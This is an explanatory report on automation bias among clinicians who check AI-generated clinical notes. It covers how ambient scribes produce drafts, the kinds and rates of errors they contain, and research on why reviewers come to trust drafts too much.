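# Automation bias when staff check AI-generated notes under time pressure

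## How AI-drafted notes are made and what checking them involves

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of doing one's own checking, so that the system's errors go uncorrected. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits described it in the 1990s, and researchers have since found it in medicine and other work where people supervise machines. It now concerns many clinical and office staff, because AI systems draft clinical notes, case records, reports and summaries. A staff member must check each draft before it becomes official, often while the next patient or client is waiting.

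In this report, a draft is the text an AI system generates, before a person has accepted it. The reviewer is the staff member who must check and accept the draft, and the source is the recording, transcript or set of records the system used to make it. Verification means comparing the draft's statements with the source or with the reviewer's own memory of the event. Reading a draft for grammar and tone is a different task, though the two look almost the same to an observer.

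Most of the direct evidence comes from health care, and much of it concerns ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note from it. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, contrasts these tools with older dictation software, which requires the doctor to compose the note aloud. With an ambient scribe, the doctor talks to the patient and the software composes the note.

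### From recording to signature

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to a clinic with her daughter after two weeks of chest tightness. She says she takes 5 mg of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. Ten minutes later, her daughter finds the box, which is labelled 10 mg. The doctor asks about pain down the left arm, and the patient shakes her head. She mentions her father had a heart attack at 60. The doctor presses on her breastbone and finds it tender but does not say so.

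*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of DAX Copilot, a commercial scribe, in which clinicians asked everyone in the room for permission, started the recording in a mobile app and stopped it when the visit ended. The microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Every later stage works from those numbers, so anything that made no sound, such as a shaken head or a tender breastbone, is lost. Doctors can get round this by describing the examination aloud, which Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics (2026) is "a little weird if you have never done that before".

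Speech recognition then converts the numbers into words. The software estimates which sequence of words best fits the signal and the patterns in its training data. Several sequences may fit, especially when people talk fast, talk over each other or have an accent that was rare in the training data. A further step groups stretches of speech by voice and assigns each voice a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. An error in this step can change the meaning even when every word is correct. For example, the doctor's question about arm pain can become the patient's report of it. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* examines Note Buddy, an in-house scribe at Singapore General Hospital that labels the speaker and language of each word because consultations there can mix languages.

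The resulting transcript goes to a language model, along with instructions about the form of the note. The model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation of the text so far. Note Buddy passes a mixed-language transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4o without translating it first, while Noteless, the product in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, combines several language models with a customised prompt and supplementary rules.

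At this stage the software selects, condenses and rearranges, so the draft is not a direct record of what people said. It may keep the 5 mg but drop the correction, or move the father's heart attack into the patient's own history. The model may also add a fabrication, which is a statement that the source does not support (many papers call it a hallucination). KFF Health News gives the example of a note that included a planned referral to a neurologist, which the doctor may never have mentioned. An omission is a relevant fact that the source establishes but the draft leaves out. The missing note of the tender breastbone fits neither definition, because the finding was not in the recording and only the doctor can add it from memory.

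Kuhn reports that when Anderson and colleagues tested five scribes in simulated visits, about a fifth of the errors in the transcripts carried through to the notes. A note can therefore be sound despite a faulty transcript, and it can also be wrong when the transcript is perfect.

In the DAX Copilot pilot, the draft was most often ready in under a minute. The doctor reads it, makes any changes that seem necessary, and signs it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible and accountable for what enters the record. It requires the user to check the output every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", but doesn't specify how many minutes that is.

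### What the reviewer can check against

What a reviewer can consult depends on when the checking happens and on whether the reviewer was there.

| Moment | Memory | Transcript | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft appears just after the visit | Fresh | Available in some products | Available in fewer |
| End of a full clinic | Mixed with other visits | As above | As above |
| Weeks after signature | Faded | Often deleted | Usually deleted |
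| A colleague later reads an AI summary of the file | None | Seldom in the file | Seldom in the file |

Access to audio varies between suppliers. Twofold discards the audio after transcribing it and keeps the transcript until the user deletes it. A reviewer unsure whether the patient said "fifteen" or "fifty" can therefore check only the software's transcript, which may be wrong. According to Patient Notes' *Access to audio files*, the company keeps recordings for up to 30 days, but only its chief executive and chief technology officer may open them. EverHealth deletes the audio when the clinician finalises the note, and UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. Many US institutions never receive the audio, and most delete the transcript once the note is final, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog account of an article in the *New England Journal of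 Medicine*.

There are good privacy reasons for deleting the recording and transcript, and NHS England permits this after sign-off, unless an organisation needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. But staff can check the note against them only before they are deleted. After that, the only way to settle a doubt about the note is to ask people what they remember.

Using the tool may weaken reviewers' memory. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. It suggests that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall patient details less well than if they had written the notes. epocrates, reporting on a review of the technology, mentions anecdotes of this among heavy users. Anecdotes are weak evidence, but the possibility matters because memory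 is the only thing many reviewers can check a note against quickly enough.

A clinician who was present at the consultation can still be unable to check the note from memory if the patient spoke a language the clinician does not understand. When an AI scribe has translated the consultation, NHS England advises that someone who understands the language may need to confirm the translation.

Some reviewers were not present for the events they are checking, such as a doctor who takes over a ward and receives an AI summary of a three-week stay, or a social worker who inherits a case. They have to check the summary against the file. Unlike audio, the file lasts, but reading it takes the time that the summary was supposed to save. These reviewers also can't remember details that would help them spot errors. A doctor who saw the amlodipine box may notice a wrong dose without looking for one, but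 a newcomer would find 5 mg and 10 mg equally plausible. And if an earlier note in the file is wrong, a summary that repeats it accurately will pass verification.

### Bias, complacency, overreliance, anchoring

Four terms describe how a reviewer can come to accept a bad draft. The examples return to the patient with chest tightness.

| Term | Meaning | Example in a note |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Letting automated output replace one's own checking, so that its errors pass | The draft gives a dose, so the doctor does not think back to the box |
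| Complacency | Reduced monitoring of an automated system that is usually right | After 200 clean drafts, the doctor skims the medication list |
| Overreliance | Accepting an AI output that is wrong | "Reports pain down left arm" enters the record as drafted |
| Anchoring | The pull that the first figure or text seen exerts on later judgement | The draft calls the pain "severe"; the doctor, who would have written "mild", settles on "moderate" |

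Overreliance is an outcome that researchers can count if they know which drafts are wrong. The other terms are explanations, and researchers do not clearly separate them. Alberdi et al. (2009) list several overlapping labels and argue that complacency often looks like the natural explanation when the real cause is how people make decisions under uncertainty.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital nurse who, while fetching medication, noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen did not match the patient's medication record, but trusted the screen. The patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, and by the next morning had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. The nurse saw the conflict, so inattention cannot explain the error. A doctor could do the same with an AI draft by reading "5 mg", half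 remembering 10, and assuming that the draft is more accurate than their memory.

### From cockpits to clinics

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did the early work, studying how people use automated aids in flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flying tasks on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them the aid could fail but the gauges could not.

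The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without one missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though they estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below the actual 94%. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 against 83.68), so an aid can improve average performance while introducing errors that people would not make alone.

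Human-factors papers still use a distinction from this line of work between two kinds of error. An "omission error" happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a "commission error" happens when a person follows an aid's wrong instruction. Papers on clinical notes use "omission" differently, to mean a fact missing from the note. Below, "omission" always has that second meaning, and "missed" describes something a reviewer failed to notice.

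For years researchers treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought the two together and gave attention a central role in both. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects both experts and beginners, and training or instructions do not prevent it, which is discouraging for any organisation whose main safeguard is a reminder to check carefully.

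Medicine had meanwhile adopted decision support, software that warns about a prescription or suggests a diagnosis. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research from several fields with health care in mind. As in the flight simulator, the software mostly improved performance, but people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found the bias even when people had only one task, contrary to the view that it needs several competing tasks. The task was typically diagnosis, where confirming that the machine was right took a lot of work. They also criticised the lack of studies with a control condition in which people worked without the aid, as they found only a few.

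Studies of automation bias need a control condition without the software, because people also make mistakes unaided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) included one. In the study, 120 medical students prescribed for invented patients, each of whose medication lists contained one drug that the patient should not have. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios with no decision support and in 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, they missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios and dropped the safe one in 64.3%. The gap between 49.1% and 77.8% measures automation bias for the missed drugs, since students would have made the rest of those errors without the software.

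### Why prose is harder to check than a recommendation

The prescribing students had an easier job in one respect than someone reviewing a clinical note, because each alert named one drug and one problem. They could remove the drug or override the alert with a reason, and they had easy access to a standard drug reference. Even so, most followed the false alerts. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, was similarly simple, with one suggested category for each image. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

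A drafted note contains dozens of claims, and any wrong ones are not marked. Suppose the note on the woman with chest tightness has 40 statements, counting symptoms, durations, denials, doses, findings and plans. If finding the matching passage in the transcript takes ten seconds per statement, checking them all would take nearly seven minutes. Kuhn reports that the primary care physicians followed by North and colleagues spent a mean of 4.16 minutes on a whole note after the scribe was introduced, down from 5.11. On these rough figures, checking every statement would take more time than the scribe saves. Reviewers therefore have to choose what to check, and a well-written draft gives them few clues about where the errors are.

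Kuhn suspects that polish does further harm, because readers may check a note less closely if it sounds as though a clinician wrote it. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent generated text worsens automation bias. Longer text may not make readers more biased. The prescribing students showed no more bias in scenarios with 17 pieces of information than in scenarios with six, although they were still answering one alert at a time.

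A reviewer can work hard on a draft, cutting repetition and restoring familiar phrasing, without comparing any statement with the source. Physicians complain about the length and style of drafts, so there is plenty of this editing to do. The finished note can then look carefully checked while still listing the wrong amlodipine dose, 5 mg.

Omissions pose a separate difficulty because even a reviewer who questions every sentence in the draft can miss what was left out. To find an omission, the reviewer has to recall or look up what the visit established and then check whether the draft includes it.

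## Which errors drafts contain and which are hard to notice

It helps to distinguish five kinds of draft error, including omissions, because each takes a different kind of checking to find. The table gives real examples from *One note in three*, by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), a census of errors made by three commercial ambient scribes.

| Error | Example | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
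| Omission | The doctor tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis. The draft has the advice but no diagnosis. | Recall or list what the visit established, then look for each item in the draft |
| Fabrication | The recording of the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible. The draft records an aspirin allergy. | Remember that nobody said it, or search the whole source and find nothing |
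| Wrong attribution | The patient's maternal grandmother had cancer. The draft gives the cancer to the patient's mother. | Find the passage and work out who was speaking and about whom |
| Altered detail | The doctor prescribes up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The draft says "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. | Compare every number, name and negative with the exact words |
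| Uncertainty turned into fact | The doctor offers a choice between two antibiotics. The draft lists both as prescribed. | Check how firmly the speaker put it and whether the thing has happened yet |

A reviewer checking a draft against the transcript can confirm a true statement by finding the passage that supports it, but has to read the whole transcript to establish that a fabricated statement has no basis. A reviewer who remembers the consultation can sometimes spot a fabrication much faster. For example, two of the three products put physical examination findings into drafts of telephone consultations, and a doctor who has just finished such a call knows that it included no examination. In one of those calls, the doctor had said aloud that an examination wasn't possible, but the draft described the rash as if the doctor had seen it.

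Other errors are hard to catch with a quick search because the words do appear in the source. One doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Two products recorded the splint as care the patient had received. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find the term but would have to read on to learn that the doctor had withdrawn the proposal.

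Each altered detail is easy to check, but there are many of them, and the wrong value is often plausible. In the census, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test of a scribe that uses video as well as sound, lists a strength of 145 mg recorded as 160 mg and a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies.

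### How the census worked

Fox and the other authors work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems. They used none of its products in the measurements, and they released their prompts and results. Still, their advice that buyers should ask how an error rate was measured is in the company's commercial interest.

They ran 142 consultations through the three products in June and August 2026. Fifty-seven were recordings of UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and 40 were scenarios the authors had written. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes, all of them unreviewed drafts.

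An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then searched every note twelve times, eleven times each for a different kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which come from different developers, each received these candidates with the full note and transcript and were told to refute them if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements.

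Only 618 candidate errors remained, about one in ten. Many were duplicates, and the authors estimate that about 265 were distinct. At least one of the remaining errors appeared in 177 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The products worked without a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%.

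The share of notes with an error ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products. The product with the lowest rate received transcripts while the other two worked from audio, so these figures don't rank the products fairly. The authors' own scenarios did not inflate the total, because they produced fewer faulty notes than the UK recordings, where the rate was 43.4%.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidate errors the models had rejected. A physician among the authors judged 20 of 21 surviving candidates to be real errors, and an independent clinician did the same for 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real. The models may have rejected real errors, or clinicians asked to check a suspected error may tend to agree that it is one. The samples are too small and one-sided to show which explanation is right.

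The surviving errors were concentrated in a few parts of the note. Of the 618 errors, 111 involved allergies and medication, and 93 were invented identities. One patient whose name was inaudible appears in the draft as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Another 46 were plans or options written up as completed actions, such as an ECG (heart tracing) that the patient still had to book. In several of these groups, the draft often had a specific detail where the recording had a gap, with nothing to show the reviewer that it was a guess.

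Summaries of written records can go wrong in the same way. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits, with identifying details blanked out. 42% of the summaries contained fabrications and 47% had omissions. The most common fabrication was text filling one of the blanks. In one summary, this text attributed the patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The next most common was specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. The study used a 2023 model, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but an invented referral would still look reasonable to a reviewer who had never met the patient.

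### Why published error rates disagree

The number of errors counted in the census depended heavily on the instruction given to the reviewing model. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and reviewed the candidates again using the same model, evidence and settings. They changed only the instruction, telling the model to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one. The model upheld 79.0% of the candidates under this lenient instruction, compared with 9.3% under the original strict one.

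The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% under the strict instruction to 96.5% under the lenient one. The choice of model mattered too, but less. GPT-5.5, working alone under the strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the same notes. None of these figures is the true rate. The strict figure counts errors that are hard to defend, and the lenient one counts everything a careful colleague might fix. For example, when the candidate error was text under the wrong heading, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of cases and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. The headline figure of 31.3% is near the strict end of the range.

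Measured error rates also depend on who checks the notes and what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a company's AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. In another study, the measured fabrication rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the researchers accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. *Beyond human ears* notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as fabrications, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. An overall quality rating can also hide errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left something out, yet the evaluators rated every product's notes good or excellent.

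The same drafts can also have a much lower error rate per sentence than per note. Fifty doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences. If fabrications were spread randomly at that rate, about 45% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one. Real errors probably cluster in some notes, so the true share would be lower.

The studies differ most in the share of errors that were omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), medical residents and researchers read 11 scripted visits aloud to two products. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors across 31 of them. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues found a share of 76.3% across five products, and Kernberg and colleagues found 86.3% in notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts.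 In the census, the share was 23.1%.

This is weak evidence that omissions are rarer than the earlier audits suggested. The strict panel upheld only 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions, against 24.6% of those from the search for fabrications. A model can check whether a statement appears in the transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement, and the panel was instructed to reject any candidate it could defensibly reject. It also didn't count a fact as omitted if it was recorded anywhere in the note, even in a section where a later reader wouldn't look for it. That was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions examined. If the panel had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

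The studies' results are closer when counted by note rather than by error. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and physicians in the UC Davis pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reported omissions in 18% of the drafts they assessed.

### How drafts compare with notes people write

An error rate for AI drafts does not show whether they are worse than the notes clinicians would have written themselves. Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared the two in a study for the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 people, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes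 without knowing who or what had written them.

The human notes scored higher than the AI scribes' notes in all five cases. The gap was especially large for a patient with acute low back pain, where The Hospitalist reports average scores out of 50 of 43.8 for the human notes and 20.3 for the AI scribes' notes. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician mentions accented speech in two visits, background noise in one, and masks on both patient and clinician in one.

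The scores cover organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so a draft could score low without containing false statements. Raters can also disagree badly on this scale. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note were almost unrelated. But random disagreement is unlikely to produce the same result in all five cases. A more serious limit is that the people were writing for a study and might have done worse at the end of a full clinic.

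In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 in the UK notes and 7.1 in the US notes. More than half of the discrepancies in the UK notes were missing facts. Clinicians also recorded uncertain statements as fact, as when "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

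This was a demanding standard, because clinicians leave some facts out of a good note on purpose. A clinician writing a note may omit a fact after deciding it doesn't matter, but when an AI draft omits one, no clinician has made that decision until a reviewer notices the gap and accepts it.

### When the interpreter makes the mistake

Some errors occur before the software starts summarising. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested whether an interpreter's mistakes pass into drafts. They scripted five visits in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students acted out the visits, and two AI scribes drafted notes from the recordings.

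One product's drafts repeated 11 of the 20 errors and the other's repeated 12. The drafts repeated far more of the mistakes in interpreting the patient's words (8 and 10 out of 10) than of those in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). The test was small, and the products have probably changed since August 2025, but the individual cases show how little a reviewer's memory can help catch such errors.

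In one visit, the interpreter left out that a child wheezed. One product included the wheezing from the original Spanish, and the other omitted it. The incomplete draft matches what a clinician who speaks no Spanish heard, so even a careful clinician might delete the wheezing from the correct draft.

In another visit, the clinician asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient answered no. Both drafts record that the patient denied having either symptom. That record matches the clinician's question and the answer that came back, so the clinician has no reason to doubt it. The researchers counted such denials as repeated interpreter errors. Without these denials, the totals fall to 9 and 11.

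A draft can also accurately record what the clinician said and still mislead a later reader. One clinician told the patient not to use a steroid cream for more than 10 days, but the interpreter left out the limit. One product recorded the limit, which the researchers counted as avoiding the error. Anyone reading that note would wrongly assume the patient had heard the limit.

### How often reviewers notice each kind

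The census counted errors in drafts that no clinician had reviewed, so it can't show which errors a signing clinician would have caught. *From authoring to editing* notes the same gap in studies of scribes in use, which have measured time and workload but not whether clinicians find the errors.

Many writers believe omissions are the hardest errors to find. Biro gives the usual reason, that a reviewer can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to remember what is missing. Remembering is harder when the reviewer has seen several other patients since the visit. *For the record*, a review written for dentists, and *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) make similar arguments. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal drafting, goes further, arguing that a lawyer can find a missing authority only by repeating the research the tool was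 supposed to do. These claims all rest on reasoning about how review works, and none of these works measured how often reviewers find each kind of error.

Few measurements exist, and they don't clearly support the claim that omissions are harder to notice than factual errors. In the study described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of them with planted errors. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. However, four errors are too few to rule out a difference, and findings about message replies may not apply to clinical notes.

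Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, found that clinicians identified only 50.4% of the omissions in AI-written medical summaries, even though they had the source beside them and didn't have to rely on memory. This preliminary study of 75 reviews gives no matching figure for fabrications, so it doesn't show whether reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors. Automated checkers have much more trouble detecting omissions than added or altered text, but that doesn't establish that people do too.

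Some omissions may also be harder to notice than others. In the notes used in the companion paper, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, so a draft could leave a drug out of the medication list but mention it in the plan. A reviewer who reads the plan may then feel sure that the note covers the drug. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice such omissions.

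So far, the claim that fluent errors are harder to notice also rests on argument. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, suggest that AI errors may stand out less than clinicians' own and so slip through routine review. Fox and colleagues think readers take an exact but invented date as a sign of care, and say this is an inference. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, gives examples of both an obvious error and a fluent one. The software turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch for "plant care", which almost any reader would notice. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer history. The second error is an ordinary medical sentence, but the cardiologists caught it too, perhaps because it is not advice a cardiologist would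 give.

Such anecdotes can't settle the question, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice. A proper test would plant odd-looking and plausible errors of equal seriousness in the same drafts and count how many of each clinicians miss.

Feedback from real visits only covers errors that physicians noticed and reported. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that physicians at a large US hospital system sent about drafts from Abridge, a commercial scribe. Medication errors made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments, and statements or histories attached to the wrong person made up 9.5%. Physicians also reported omissions, including examination findings and surgical discussions, so reviewers do sometimes notice missing information. But physicians commented on only 467 of 50,123 visits, and 415 of the 470 physicians never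 commented. Those 415 may have had no errors to correct, corrected errors without reporting them, or missed them.

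## How reviewers come to trust a draft

Some of the physicians who never commented on their drafts may have trusted them too much to look for errors. Researchers and clinicians have suggested several sources of this trust: a run of correct drafts, fluent wording, the tool's usefulness, doubt about one's own memory, and the effort of checking. Few studies have examined any of these with clinical notes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person answers a question and an AI suggests an answer, and the results may not apply to a page of prose.

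### A run of correct drafts

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in one draft after another may come to expect that the next will be right too, and read it less closely. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, an interview study, one clinician was glad that the scribe made mistakes. The clinician predicted that with a fully accurate tool, "after ten, twenty sessions, people would be confident in it" and would rely on it too much. Growing trust is not always careless, however. A physician interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* reported trusting the scribe more over time, but had also learned its limitations and found ways to work around them.

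In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. What appeared to be an AI system suggested a category for every image. By design, its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

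| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got over half of these images wrong. That group had only five people, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Reading times also fell during the session, which could reflect growing trust or just practice.

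The experiment tests how people respond to advice, which is a different task from checking a note. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the results do not describe any tool in use. The design also cannot show that the ten correct suggestions caused the trust, because every radiologist saw them. Testing that would require a second group that saw wrong suggestions from the start.

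*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell less for moderately experienced readers, from 60.0% to 46.7%, and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, but the result suggests that experts are not always as easily misled as they were in the mammogram study.

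Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied an AI assistant's track record. Psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how often students switched to the AI's answer.

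In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been right, compared with 61% for one that had always been wrong. In a second experiment, without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The students' trust was high from the start and fell only when they found out about mistakes.

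Staff who sign notes are more like the students who got no feedback, since they seldom learn later whether a draft was right. A doctor who has signed 200 drafts without finding an error may have missed some. If the doctor starts to check less, they will find fewer errors, and the tool will seem to have improved.

### Fluent wording

There are no direct tests of whether fluent text makes reviewers less careful. The closest evidence is a third experiment by Jones and colleagues, which compared a conversation with an AI to a one-line hint that gave an answer without reasons. The final question was one that each student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. The conversation persuaded 42% of students to switch, and the hint persuaded 17%.

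Fluency may have contributed to that gap, but the AI also gave reasons and responded to objections during the conversation, and a clinical note does neither. The experiment shows that an AI can talk people out of correct answers, but it does not show that well-written notes discourage checking.

A study of hospital summaries at NYU Langone Health in New York comes closer to the task. The study's lead author, William Small, warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". The article says that attending (senior) physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted summaries. The paper itself is more cautious about the cause.

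Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, compared two summaries of each of 100 hospital admissions from December 2023, one written by the patient's clinicians and one drafted from the record by a tool using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in training) spent ten minutes reading each patient's record and had three minutes to improve each summary, without being told which ones came from the AI. On average, they changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the clinicians' versions.

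Eight attending physicians then compared the edited accounts in pairs, giving 200 ratings. They judged that the clinician-written version had fewer fabrications and other errors in 52 ratings (26.0%) and that the AI-drafted version had fewer in 19 (9.5%). They saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52 ratings that favoured the clinician-written version, they described the difference as slight. They also found the AI-drafted accounts more complete, and the overall scores did not differ significantly.

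These results fit the idea that residents trusted the AI drafts too readily, but they don't establish it. Without a count of the errors in each version before editing, nobody can tell whether the residents were worse at catching errors in the AI drafts or had more errors to catch. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause, alongside the model's training, how the tool processed the records, the prompt and the study's design. They also acknowledge that three minutes may have been too short, which could have increased the number of errors left in.

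The attending physicians attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward language and events in the wrong order, which does not fit well with the idea that reviewers trust drafts because they are polished. The tool often scrambled the chronology because it summarised summaries, a workaround for models that could not take in a whole record at once. Newer models don't need that workaround, so the same study might turn out differently today.

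### Usefulness

People can also rely on a tool because it saves time, without being convinced it is accurate. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and its affiliated university. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documentation at least once a week. Most of them used ChatGPT, often for discharge summaries and referral or discharge letters, so the results concern general chatbots more than ambient scribes.

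The regular users gave the output's accuracy a mean trust score of only 44.4 out of 100, and 73.2% were concerned about factual errors, similar to the 77.1% among other staff. But they estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day. After adjustment for trust, age, profession and other differences, each extra 10 points on the usefulness scale was associated with 1.9 times the odds of being a regular user (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 3.50).

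That result links finding the tools useful to using them. The survey did not report whether people who found them more useful checked less. They plausibly may, because checking takes up some of the time saved, which is what makes the tools attractive. Some physicians in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* felt that careful review took away much of the efficiency they had hoped for.

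The survey's figures on checking are among the few available for AI-drafted documents. Regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of the 56 (64.3%) had met at least one clinically relevant error, defined as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if left uncorrected. Those who trusted the output more tended to check less of it (correlation −0.31, 95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06). A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that the ranking by trust is the exact reverse of the ranking by checking. The correlation here is modest, and differences in trust would account for only about a tenth of the variation in those rankings.

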